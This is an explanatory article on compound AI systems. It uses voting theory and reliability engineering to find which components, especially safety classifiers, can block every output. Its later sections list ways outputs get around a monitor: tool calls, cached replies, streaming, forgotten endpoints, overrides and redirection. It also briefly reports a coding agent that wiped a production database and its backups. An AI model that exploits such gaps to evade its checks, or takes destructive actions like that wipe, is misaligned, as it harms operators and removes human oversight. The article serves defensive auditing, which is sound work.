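# Pivotal and veto components in AI systems built from several models

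## What makes a component critical

A compound AI system is a product whose output comes from several interacting components, which may be models, classifiers, tools or rules, instead of one call to one model. An example is a chatbot that sends each question to one of several language models, searches a document store before it replies and runs a safety check on the reply. One component can fail for an afternoon without any user noticing, while the failure of another takes the whole product offline. People who run such systems or judge their safety need to know which components can change an output, which can stop every output, and whether a single safety check can do so on its own.

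Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, define a compound AI system broadly as any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. They credit this wording to Zaharia and colleagues (2024) and note that researchers often use "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" for much the same thing. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, add that explicit control logic connects the components, determining which one processes an input, what context it receives and how the intermediate results combine. They sort the common layouts into eight patterns, of which three matter most here.

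A router chooses which of several models handles each request. It saves money because many requests are easy. On 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, Gravara and colleagues found that cheap models such as Llama3.2-3B solved 78%, while the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times as much per query. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan lost this automatic switching in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Microsoft also has a router, which chooses among 28 models according to the company's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026).

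Retrieval plus generation pairs a language model with a retriever, which fetches passages from a database or search index and adds them to the model's input. The retriever supplies information that is private or newer than the model's training data. In the guardrail pattern, filters check a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses this pattern for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results.

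### A system with four components

A small example is enough to define the main terms. A router R receives each request and passes it to one of two generators, A and B, which are language models that can each write a reply. An output classifier C then checks the reply. C is a monitor, meaning a component that judges an output or action and may block it. An output that reaches the user counts as delivered, as does an action that the system carries out. The system delivers an output if R works, C approves, and at least one of A and B works. With 1 for "works" or "approves" and 0 for anything else, the result is

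R × C × max(A, B).

Four components with two states each have sixteen combinations, and only three of them give 1. These are the winning sets, the sets of components whose working or approving is enough for delivery:

- R, C and A
- R, C and B
- R, C, A and B

The "at least one" in the rule assumes that R supports failover, meaning that it tries the other model when the first is down. Without failover, a request sent to A while A was down would fail even if B was working. Microsoft's router by default redirects a request to the next most appropriate model when one has a transient fault. Customers can restrict the router to models they have approved, and the restriction also applies during failover, so if a customer approves only one model, the router has no other model to try.

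### Pivotal components, vetoes and blocking sets

A component is pivotal if changing its state would change the result, given the states of all the others. A component can therefore become pivotal without changing. If A and B can each do the same job, for example, A is pivotal only when B has failed, because otherwise B can take over.

| State of the components | Result | Pivotal components |
|---|---|---|
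| All work and C approves | delivered | R, C |
| B is down, the rest work | delivered | R, A, C |
| A and B are both down | stopped | A, B |
| C refuses, the rest work | stopped | C |
| R is down and C refuses | stopped | none |

The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of voting, where a "simple game" classifies every possible coalition of voters as winning or losing. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) applies simple games to machinery, with components in place of voters. Voting theorists mostly say "critical" for pivotal, and they tend to apply it only to members of winning coalitions. In *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008), for example, a player is critical in a winning coalition that would lose without it. For a system that breaks down, it matters as much which failed components would restore service if repaired. If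 A and B are both down and repairing either one would restore service, both are pivotal even though the system is not working. Indices such as Banzhaf's turn counts of these situations into a number for each component.

A veto component belongs to every winning set, so the system delivers no output without it. In the example, R and C are vetoes, but A and B are not, since each is missing from one winning set. *The power of the largest player* (2018) calls the opposite extreme a null player, which belongs to no minimal winning coalition. A winning coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to win. A third generator that the router could never select would be null, and however good it was, it would not affect any output.

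Components that have no veto individually can still stop every output together. A blocking set is a set of components whose joint failure or refusal stops every output. A and B form one, because R and C cannot deliver anything by themselves. R alone is also a blocking set, and so is C, because each has a veto. The minimal blocking sets are {R}, {C} and {A, B}, since removing a member from any of them leaves a set that no longer blocks. Reliability engineers call these minimal cut sets. They call the minimal sets that can deliver an output minimal path sets, which here are {R, C, A} and {R, C, B}.

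Papers define "blocking" slightly differently. *The topology of simple games* (2025) uses it for a set that loses on its own and whose complement (everything outside the set) also loses. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* requires only that the complement lose. A set such as {R, C, A}, which can deliver an output when it works and stops every output when it fails, is therefore blocking only under the second definition. That broader definition is the useful one for questions about outages, where it doesn't matter what the failed components could have done if they were working.

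A system with no veto components can still be fragile. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) uses a five-component system whose minimal path sets are {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. No component appears in all four sets, so no single failure stops the system, and an audit only for single points of failure would pass it. But every path set contains component 1 or component 2, so the system fails if both of them fail.

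All of these labels depend on what counts as the result. In the four-component example, R is a veto over delivery because the rule makes it one. When OpenAI's router broke for part of a day in August 2025, users still received answers, but worse ones. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". The router was pivotal for quality but, on this evidence, not a veto over delivery. A retriever can behave similarly, since a model that receives no documents may still write a fluent reply from memory.

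### When an extra component makes things worse

The example is monotone, which means that adding a working component to a winning set never makes it lose, so a short list of minimal winning sets describes the whole system. Voting theory usually includes monotonicity in its definition of a simple game.

Adding a model to a real system can make it worse at some tasks, even when every model works perfectly. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and for Microsoft's router the effective window equals that of the smallest model in the pool. Adding a smaller model therefore lowers the limit for every request that goes through the router (InfoQ, 2026). Suppose a pool holds one model with room for 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) and its owner adds a cheap one with room for 32,000. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, which always succeeded before, now succeeds only if the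 router happens to pick the larger model.

Anthropic's safeguards can cause a similar reversal in a different way. Their classifiers check retrieved material as well as the user's message, so a web page or file can trigger them. A request that the chosen model would have answered without web search may then get no answer from that model, even though the search tool worked correctly. The terms above still apply in such cases, but a set that contains a winning set may lose, so the shortcut no longer works and the combinations have to be checked individually.

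### This output and any output

The question "which component matters?" can mean two things, and the answers can differ for the same system. An investigator may want to know which component decided a particular output, while a designer or regulator more often wants to know which components could ever decide an output.

When R sends a request to A and C approves the reply while B is idle, A writes every word the user reads. A still isn't needed for delivery, because B would have replied in its place. C is pivotal, although it does nothing visible, because it could have blocked the reply. Even a long run of such requests wouldn't reveal C's power, since a veto that C never uses leaves only a record of approvals. A component can also decide a particular output without having any general power over the system, as A does on a day when B is down.

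The gap is wider in systems whose connections change from one request to the next. Lee and colleagues model a compound system as a graph in which each connection switches on or off depending on the query and the intermediate results, so a component may be on the path of one query but not the next. An investigator can therefore answer their question by tracing the path of a single request, but a designer cannot.

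A user who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the language model declined or a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic's developer interface reports both as a refusal, but when a classifier was responsible, a separate field identifies which one. Without that field, an investigator reading the log could not tell the two cases apart.

### Three states of a monitor

Roughly speaking, a generator either works or fails, but a monitor can approve, refuse or be absent. "C has failed" is therefore significantly ambiguous when C is a monitor, because it could refer to any of these states.

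Disabling the monitor, C, can have opposite effects depending on how it happens. If a bad update makes C refuse everything, nothing that generators A and B write reaches the user. If an engineer removes C and connects the generators directly to the user, everything they write gets through, including harmful text.

When a monitor is unexpectedly unavailable, for example because its server has crashed, the outcome depends on whether the surrounding software is fail-closed or fail-open. A fail-closed system stops outputs when the monitor does not respond, so absence has the same effect as refusal. A fail-open system lets them through, so the delivery rule becomes R × max(A, B), and R and A can deliver without C. C can therefore be a veto component, because its refusal stops every output, even though the system can deliver when C is absent. A fail-open system with no monitor also produces the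 same outputs as one whose monitor approves everything, so counting deliveries cannot distinguish them.

A classifier that flags a request may block it or send it to another model. When one of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flags a request to Opus 5, the system by default reruns it on the less capable Opus 4.8, which answers unless its own safeguards also block the request. A classifier against distillation (here, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning) blocks the request outright. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation, and developers who use the API get no fallback until they configure one. The same classifier can therefore stop a request under one customer's settings and only redirect it under another's. When several monitors vote, the approval rule determines how much power each one has.

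### What goes wrong when people misjudge a component

An operator who overlooks a veto will buy a spare for A but leave R without one, so R can still take down the whole system. A pivotal monitor creates a different problem, the false block, in which it stops an acceptable output. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and redirected to a weaker model, knowing that many were harmless. A later update cut biology-related redirections by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. That figure counts all such redirections, so it is not a rate of false blocks, but it gives an idea of how much one classifier's boundary can move.

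Redundancy can create misplaced trust, because B protects against the loss of A only if the two do not fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents based on similar models can share the same weaknesses. Responsibility for harm is harder still to assign. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that accountability requires tracing decisions through the whole system, because explanations of a single model miss what happens between components. The definition of "pivotal" helps partly with that tracing. If A writes something harmful and C approves it, both were pivotal, because a refusal by either would have prevented the harm. But if R is down and C is refusing everything, an investigator who checks the four components one at a time will find none whose repair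 alone would have restored service, even though repairing R and C together would have done so.

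## Calculating vetoes and pivots from the design

Anyone who knows the rule for when a compound AI system delivers an output can calculate its vetoes and pivots without running it. For the router R, the output classifier C and the generators A and B, the rule was R × C × max(A, B). The calculation needs only the rule, but errors in the rule can make the results wrong.

### Simple games and structure functions

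Game theorists and reliability engineers independently developed the same mathematics. In game theory, a simple game is a monotone function that gives each set of players the value 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, where the empty set loses and the full set wins. Engineers use a structure function φ, which takes the state of each component (0 for failed, 1 for working) and returns the state of the system. φ is 0 when every component has failed and 1 when every component works, and it never falls when a component recovers. A set S wins in the game exactly when φ equals 1 with the members of S working and all other components failed. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* credits a 1990 monograph by Ramamurthy with showing how the two fields' terms correspond.

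The example is also a weighted voting game, in which each player has a weight and a set wins if its weights add up to at least a quota. Not every simple game can be described this way, but this one can if R and C have a weight of 2 each, A and B have a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 5. R and C together reach only 4, as do R, A and B, but R, C and either generator reach 5. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) works through the same game, and its figures for A and B match the ones below.

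### One test per component

In a monotone system, component i is a veto if and only if the system fails to deliver with i switched off and everything else on. Testing this takes much less work than listing every winning set and checking that i belongs to all of them, because n components have 2ⁿ combinations.

Component i is a veto exactly when the set of all other components loses. If i is a veto, that set loses because it lacks i. Conversely, suppose the set of all other components loses, and let S be any set that lacks i. If S won, then by monotonicity the set of all other components would also win, because it contains S. Every set without i therefore loses, which makes i a veto.

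For n components this takes n evaluations of the rule. In the example:

- without R: 0 × 1 × max(1, 1) = 0, so R is a veto
- without C: 1 × 0 × max(1, 1) = 0, so C is a veto
- without A: 1 × 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, so A is not
- without B: 1 × 1 × max(1, 0) = 1, so B is not

The same idea works for blocking sets of any size. To find the minimal cut sets, an engineer tests single components, then pairs, skipping any pair that contains a cut set already found. R and C are cut sets by themselves, so the only pair left to test is A and B. Switching both off gives 1 × 1 × max(0, 0) = 0. The complete list is therefore {R}, {C} and {A, B}, and finding it takes five evaluations. A system of 20 components has 20 singles, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a search that stops at triples needs at most 1,350 evaluations, compared with about a million for all combinations.

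Testing a monitor requires first deciding what 0 stands for. If the test is whether C can block every output, 0 has to mean that C refuses, not that C is absent.

### Counting pivots

The veto test gives a yes or a no. Power indices give a number, which also separates the components that are not vetoes. The Banzhaf index of component i runs through every combination of the other components and counts those in which i is pivotal:

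Banzhaf(i) = (number of combinations in which i is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The three components other than R can each work or fail, which gives eight combinations. R is pivotal when C works and at least one generator works. This happens in three of the eight combinations, so R's index is 3/8, and C's is the same by symmetry. A is pivotal only when R and C work and B does not, so its index is 1/8, as is B's.

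These four numbers happen to add up to 1. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) calls this version the absolute index and notes that its values do not generally sum to 1. The normalized index divides each component's count by the total for all components. If a system needs all three of its components to work, for example, each has an absolute index of 1/4 and a normalized index of 1/3.

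The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a simple game, counts orders instead of combinations. The components R, C, A and B are added one at a time, with all 24 orders equally likely, and the component that first makes the set a winning one gets a point. A gets the point only when R and C come first, in either order, and B comes last. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so A's index is 1/12. B's index is also 1/12, and R and C each have half of the remaining 10/12, or 5/12.

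Reliability engineers have both indices under other names. Let r, c, a and b be the probabilities that R, C, A and B work, and assume that the four are independent. The probability that the system delivers is then

h = r × c × (a + b − ab).

Birnbaum's importance of a component is the change in h when that component goes from certainly failed to certainly working. For R this is c × (a + b − ab), which is also the probability that R is pivotal. If every probability is ½, each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other components is equally likely, so the probability of being pivotal is the number of pivotal combinations divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf index. Engineers call this special case Birnbaum's structural importance because it depends only on how the components are connected. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) confirm the identity in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean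 Functions*. For R the formula gives ½ × ¾ = 3/8, as before.

Barlow and Proschan proposed a different measure in 1975. All components start out working and fail one by one, and the importance of component i is the probability that its failure brings the system down. If the lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution, every order of failure is equally likely. Reversing an order of failure gives an order of joining, in which the component whose failure stopped the system is the one whose arrival makes it work. The measure is therefore the Shapley–Shubik index in this case. *Computing System Signatures Through Reliability Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) describes a shortcut due to Owen that avoids listing the orders by setting all the probabilities in Birnbaum's importance to a common value p and integrating from 0 to 1. For R the expression is 2p² − p³, whose integral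 is 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. For A it is p² − p³, whose integral is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The shortcut also shows how the two indices differ. Banzhaf assumes that each component works half the time, while Shapley–Shubik assumes that all components share the same working rate and averages over every rate from 0 to 1. Neither assumption fits a commercial product whose components nearly always work. The formulas in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* match Birnbaum's measure with Banzhaf's, and Barlow and Proschan's with Shapley and Shubik's, although one sentence in the paper reverses the pairing.

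Counting the orders in which components can fail can also describe the whole system. The system's "signature" lists the probability that the first failure stops it, that the second does, and so on. The example's signature is (½, ½, 0, 0). Half the time the first component to fail is R or C, which stops the service, and otherwise the second failure stops it. The five-component system described earlier is sturdier. The 2012 paper gives its signature as (0, 1/5, 3/5, 1/5, 0), so it survives any one failure and has a four in five chance of surviving a second.

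### What exact answers cost

Calculating an index exactly can mean going through all the combinations. For weighted voting games, *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) credits Prasad and Kelly with implicitly showing that the count behind the Banzhaf index is #P-complete. It also credits Deng and Papadimitriou with a similar result for the Shapley–Shubik index, and strengthens that result. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method that works for every game is unlikely to exist.

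Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's main result is that deciding in which of two weighted games a player has more power is complete for PP, a complexity class that contains all of the better-known class NP. The result holds for both indices. A designer faces this kind of problem when asking whether a new layout gives a monitor more power than the old one, and even answering "more" or "less" can take a lot of computation.

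These are all worst-case results about large games. With 20 components and an explicit rule, a laptop can evaluate all 1,048,576 combinations in seconds. Without an explicit rule, evaluating each combination means running the real system on a batch of test prompts. At ten minutes per batch, testing every combination would take about 20 years, while the 20 tests for vetoes would take a little over three hours.

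In a nested design, groups of voters decide locally and their results feed into a higher vote. The usual shortcut for calculating a voter's index multiplies its index within its group by the group's index at the next level, and so on up. In *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) found that this shortcut relies on a previously undocumented assumption they call balance, which means that a set wins exactly when its complement loses. Compound AI systems often violate balance. In the example, {R, C} and {A, B} are complements and both lose.

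Treating the two generators as one group G reproduces the error. The top level then needs R, C and G, and R is pivotal in one of the four combinations of C and G. The shortcut therefore gives R an index of 1/4 instead of the correct 3/8, because it treats G as if it worked in half of its combinations, when it works in three out of four. Randolph and colleagues correct the method by counting the winning and losing sets in every group. This is slower than the plain shortcut but still far faster than listing every combination when the groups are small.

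Sampling random combinations also saves time and is accurate enough for many purposes, but it can fail badly for vetoes. In a chain of 20 components that must all work, each component is a veto, but it is pivotal in only one of the 524,288 combinations of the others, the one in which they all work. A sample of 10,000 combinations has about a 2% chance of including that one, so an analyst would most likely report an index of zero for a component that can stop the whole system.

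### Adding working rates

If the operator knows how often each component works, Birnbaum's importance can use those rates in place of ½. Suppose that R works 99% of the time, C approves 97% of the time, and A and B each work 90% of the time. The system then delivers with probability 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.951. The importances are:

- R: 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.960
- C: 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980
- A and B: 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.10 ≈ 0.096 each

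R and C have equivalent positions in the wiring, but C now ranks above R because C works less often. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* shows the same pattern in a chain of three components with reliabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, where the least reliable one has the highest importance. If the same three components are alternatives to one another, the ranking reverses and the most reliable one matters most, because a backup for a component that almost never fails is rarely needed.

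Depending on working rates, a component without a veto can even be more important than one with a veto. If A and B ran on spare computing capacity and were each available only 30% of the time, their importance would rise to about 0.67 each, compared with 0.49 for R and 0.50 for C. R and C would still be the only components with a veto. An operator who wanted more deliveries would gain more by improving the generators, while an attacker who wanted to stop the service would still need to disable only R or C.

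Birnbaum's importance is a rate of change, so it measures the benefit of a small improvement. At the original rates, raising C from 0.97 to 0.98 adds 0.0098 to the probability of delivery, about ten times as much as raising A from 0.90 to 0.91. But A has more room to improve, and making it perfect would add 0.0096, exactly as much as making R perfect, although R's importance is ten times A's. Anyone choosing where to spend money needs to consider both importance and room for improvement.

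For a monitor such as C, the 97% combines the time it is running with the share of outputs it approves. If the other 3% are harmful outputs that C correctly refused, raising the figure to 100% would increase deliveries by removing the protection, because the delivery rule counts every output that gets through as a success. An operator who cares about harm needs separate approval rates for acceptable and harmful outputs, and should want the first to be high and the second to be low.

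### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

The Banzhaf index combines two different abilities. A component that is working may be able to stop a system that would otherwise deliver, and one that is down may be able to start the system by recovering. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it in legislative bodies. Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, give the formulas. Let s be the number of winning sets that would lose without component i, and let w be the number of all winning sets. Then

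power to prevent = s / w

power to initiate = s / (2ⁿ − w).

The example has 3 winning sets and 13 losing ones. Removing R breaks all 3 winning sets, while removing A breaks only {R, C, A}.

| Component | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3/8 | 5/12 | 1 | 3/13 |
| C | 3/8 | 5/12 | 1 | 3/13 |
| A | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/13 |

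The power to prevent describes a safety monitor best, because a monitor's job is to stop outputs that the rest of the system would have delivered. It equals 1 only for veto components, so each member of the 20-component chain scores 1 even though its Banzhaf index is close to zero. The power to initiate measures how often C's approval would be enough to turn a stopped system into a working one, which is a side effect of a monitor rather than its purpose.

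Koki and Leonardos use the Greek presidential election of December 2014 to show why the distinction matters. A candidate needed 180 of the 300 votes in parliament, so 121 opponents could block the election but could not elect anyone themselves. They did block it, and parliament had to be dissolved. Under a simple majority, the power to block and the power to elect are equal, because half of all sets win and the two formulas therefore have the same denominator. In AI systems with several required components, the two powers are much further from equal than they were in the Greek parliament.

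The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices do not distinguish the power to block an output from the power to release one. This can be seen by comparing a game with its dual, in which a set wins if its complement loses in the original. The minimal winning sets of the dual are therefore the original's minimal cut sets, which in the example are {R}, {C} and {A, B}. In a system built that way, either R or C alone could release an output. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) explains that both indices take the same values for a game and its dual, so C would still score 3/8 and 5/12. Coleman's two measures swap values, giving C a power to initiate of 1 and a power to prevent of 3/13. An auditor who saw only the Banzhaf column could not tell whether a classifier can block every output or release any output by itself.

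Coleman also considered the power of the whole body to act, usually measured as the share of all sets that win. Here it is 3/16, and each additional component that must approve halves it. He found that the United Nations Security Council's rules had nearly immobilized it from the start, and that enlarging it later reduced its power to act even more.

### Dividing credit

When separate companies supply the components, they may want to use these calculations to divide the revenue. Suppose the system earns 1 and no supplier can receive less than 0. A division belongs to the "core" if every winning set receives at least 1 in total. Otherwise the members of some winning set could run the system without the others and have more to share.

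A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player. If player i has a veto, the division that gives i everything is in the core, because every winning set contains i and so receives 1. If no player has a veto, each player i is left out of some winning set. In a core division that set must receive the whole 1, which leaves nothing for i. Every player would therefore receive 0, but the shares must add up to 1, so the core is empty.

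The argument also shows that a player without a veto receives nothing in any core division. In the example, R and C can split the revenue in any way, while A and B get 0 even though they write all the text that users read. If A received a share, R, C and B could earn more by leaving A out, and the same applies to B with the roles reversed. If the operator adds a second router, C becomes the only player with a veto and receives all the revenue in the core. C would still not be what *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) calls a dictator, a player who forms the only minimal winning coalition alone, because C needs a router and a generator to deliver anything.

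In the five-component system no component is a veto, so the core is empty and no division is stable. The Shapley–Shubik index still gives a division, with 7/30 for each of components 1, 2, 4 and 5 and 1/15 for component 3. The core describes the bargaining positions of replaceable suppliers and does not measure how much each component contributed to the product.

Dividing credit by a power index has its own weakness, because the shares depend on how someone draws the diagram. Aziz and colleagues study players who split their weight between two identities. If a single generator replaces A and B in the example, it has a third of the power on either index (normalized, in Banzhaf's case). Splitting it into A and B reduces their combined share to 1/4 on Banzhaf and 1/6 on Shapley–Shubik.

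Splitting a veto has the opposite effect. If C's supplier describes it as two classifiers that must both approve, their combined Shapley–Shubik share rises from 5/12 to 3/5, though the product behaves as before. Aziz and colleagues prove that, in weighted games, splitting a player in two can at most double its share on either index. A contract that pays by power index would need to settle the list of components first.

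### When the system is not monotone

The one-removal test relies on monotonicity, and without it the test can wrongly mark a component as a veto. For example, suppose a simplified router rejects any prompt too long for the smallest model in its pool. The pool contains a large model L and a small model S, and a compressor K can shorten long prompts before they reach the router. A user sends a prompt that fits L but not S. With every component present, K shortens the prompt and the system answers. If only K is removed, the router rejects the prompt because it is too long for S, so the test marks K as a veto. But K is not a veto, because the system would answer without it if S were also removed, leaving only L in the pool.

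The proof fails at the step from a smaller set to a larger one, because {L} wins and {L, S} loses. The failure of the largest set without K therefore doesn't show that the smaller sets inside it also fail. The test can still rule out a veto. If the system delivers with only i switched off, the remaining components form a winning set without i, so i is not a veto. If the system stops, i might be a veto, but finding out may require checking all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets without i. Removal experiments are needed to find out how often adding a component makes a real system stop.

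Power indices also become harder to interpret. Adding S breaks the system when L is present without K, and makes it work when K is present without L. In the other two combinations it changes nothing. The Banzhaf formula adds these effects as −1, +1, 0 and 0, so S has an index of zero, the same as a component that never changes the result. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) note that the formula measures an overall influence that can be positive or negative. An older definition, by Ben-Or and Linial, counts every change regardless of direction and gives S an influence of ½. For a system that may not be monotone, Ben-Or and Linial's measure is safer to report, ideally with the harmful and helpful changes listed separately.

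### What the diagram leaves out

A rule taken from a design diagram includes only the connections that someone drew. Suppose an engineer once set up a test address that sends prompts straight to A and returns the replies, and nobody removed it. The diagram still shows every output passing through a classifier, but {A} is now a winning set by itself. Switching off R or C no longer stops every output, and since R, C and B can still deliver without A, no component has a veto. C's Banzhaf index falls from 3/8 to 1/8, while A's rises from 1/8 to 7/8.

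If every request also needs a login service that the diagram omits, that service is a veto that no calculation on the diagram will find. An undocumented path can cause the opposite error, making a component look like a veto when outputs can bypass it. This is usually worse for safety, because people keep relying on that component as a check.

A structure function with two states per component also cannot represent a part that has partly failed. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* notes that real components often fail partially without stopping the system. One remedy is to write one rule for delivering any answer and another for delivering an answer of acceptable quality. This would suit a failure like that of OpenAI's router in August 2025. Engineers also use multistate models, which allow more than two levels of performance but involve many more combinations.

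A classifier that approves everything works badly but appears to work perfectly, because it is always in state 1. The calculation still makes it a veto with a power to prevent of 1, because it could refuse. Whether it would recognize a harmful output depends on its accuracy, which cannot be calculated from the wiring. Coleman made a similar point about legislatures, that power under the rules is useful for predicting behaviour but gives no basis for prediction by itself.

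## When one safety monitor can block every output

In the four-component example, the output classifier C has a veto because the delivery rule multiplies everything by C's verdict. In a real product, C has a veto only if three conditions hold. C must lie on every path by which an output can reach a user or an action can take effect. An output that C refuses must not get through later or by another route. And no other component or person can have the power to override C.

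A monitor can fail any one of the three conditions while meeting the other two. A classifier that checks chat replies but not outgoing emails fails the first. One that checks every output but only adds a warning label to suspicious ones fails the second. One that holds blocked outputs in a queue, where an administrator can release them, fails the third.

### Searching for a path around the monitor

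The path condition can be checked on a graph in which each processing step is a node and each possible handover is an arrow. A node d "dominates" a node n if every path from the entry to n goes through d, so a monitor meets the path condition exactly when it dominates delivery. One way to test this is to delete the monitor from the graph and search from the entry. If the search still reaches delivery, there is a path around the monitor.

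In the four-component example, deleting C cuts every path. Suppose generator A then gets a tool T that sends emails. Sending an email is also a delivery, so the graph gains a path from the router R through A and T that bypasses C. C still dominates chat replies but no longer dominates delivery as a whole.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for agent workflows, which are programs that chain together model calls, tools and approval steps. The software extracts the workflow graph from four common frameworks, deletes every node that stands for human approval, and checks whether any sensitive tool can still be reached. It runs all its structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. Because it deletes all the approval steps at once, a pass means that every path to a sensitive tool contains some approval step, but not necessarily the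 same one. A workflow that sends refunds to one reviewer and account closures to another passes, although neither reviewer can stop everything. Finding a single node with a veto requires deleting nodes one at a time.

Xavier and colleagues also ran a weaker check, which tests only whether a workflow has an approval step anywhere. Ten of their 18 test workflows had none, but they wrote the workflows to include known defects, so the result can't be used to estimate how often production workflows lack an approval step.

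The search's accuracy depends on the graph's. The search assumes that a request could follow any conditional arrow, so it may report a path that no real request takes. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, it recognizes human reviewers by the word "human" in a step's name. It therefore mistakes a reviewer under another name for a model call, and could presumably mistake a step called "humanize text" for a reviewer.

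The search can miss C's veto when C runs in parallel with the generator. A product may run them this way to save time, and release a reply only when both have finished. With C removed from the graph, the search still finds a path through the generator, even though no reply can leave without C's approval. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a step that waits for several others an AND-join. The search gives the right answer if it counts an AND-join as reachable only when all of its inputs are reachable.

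### The usual gaps

Security engineers call the path condition "complete mediation", meaning that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made it a design principle in 1975, and the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls it the core of access control today. It is easy to overestimate how fully a system meets this condition. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls inside the operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths from agent to system went through a check. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through a check.

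In compound AI systems, tool calls are probably the most serious gap in output monitoring. A classifier that checks the final reply runs only after the agent has used its tools, for example to send an email. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to fix a configuration error and wiped a company's production database and every backup within seconds. Its credentials allowed this, and the workflow had no human confirmation step. A check on the agent's final message would have come too late. A monitor can instead sit where the software dispatches tool calls, but *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor there observes only the actions the agent declares. Kairos places its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, which all input and output must cross.

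A system that caches replies to common questions may return one without calling C again. C approved that reply once, so it may well be harmless, but cached replies would keep going out even if C began to refuse everything. Storing verdicts has a similar effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to judge the operations that an agent requests from the operating system, and reuses each decision when the same request recurs during a run. If the judge began to decide differently partway through a run, the change would affect only new requests.

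Streaming can also let text reach the user before C checks it, because chatbots often display a reply while the model is still writing it. If C checks only complete replies, the user has already read the text by the time C blocks it, and removing it from the screen is too late. Checking every 200 tokens shortens the delay, but at 50 tokens a second, C can still be four seconds behind. C can veto streamed text only if the software holds back each batch of tokens until C approves it.

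The same model may be reachable through a second endpoint that has no classifier, such as one used by a mobile app or an overnight batch job, or a forgotten test address. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which is about gates on agents' tool calls, describes two precautions. One is a program that scans source code for calls that skip the gate. It cannot inspect third-party code, and the paper claims only that scanning makes accidental bypasses less likely. The other is a network rule that lets a tool connect only to the gate, so a direct call left in by mistake fails.

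### Whether a refusal stops anything

A monitor on every path may still be unable to block any output. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which the evaluation changes what happens. A monitor that only mediates could record refusals while every output got through. AgentBouncer enforces, because it intercepts each operation before the operating system carries it out.

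Mistakes in how steps are connected can also stop a verdict from taking effect. Chen and colleagues collected 783 workflow bugs from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and estimate that about three-quarters can't be detected from the workflow graph alone. In one report, a step that detected jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) sent its decision in a form that no later step accepted, so the check appeared in the diagram but had no effect. Other workflows requested a person's approval before any agent had produced something to approve, so the reviewer could stop every output but had nothing to judge.

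If a safety monitor only redirects the requests it refuses to another model, it has a veto over the first model but not over the whole product. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers can block answers from Opus 5, but by default Opus 4.8 can still reply.

Overrides include lists of trusted customers, a second classifier whose decision is final, and a setting that turns the monitor off. An engineer who can change that setting can override C, so anyone claiming that C has a veto should specify who can override it. A rule in the generator's own prompt does not count as a monitor, since it works only while the model follows it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that a check must be outside the model and must also cover every path.

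### The forced-block test

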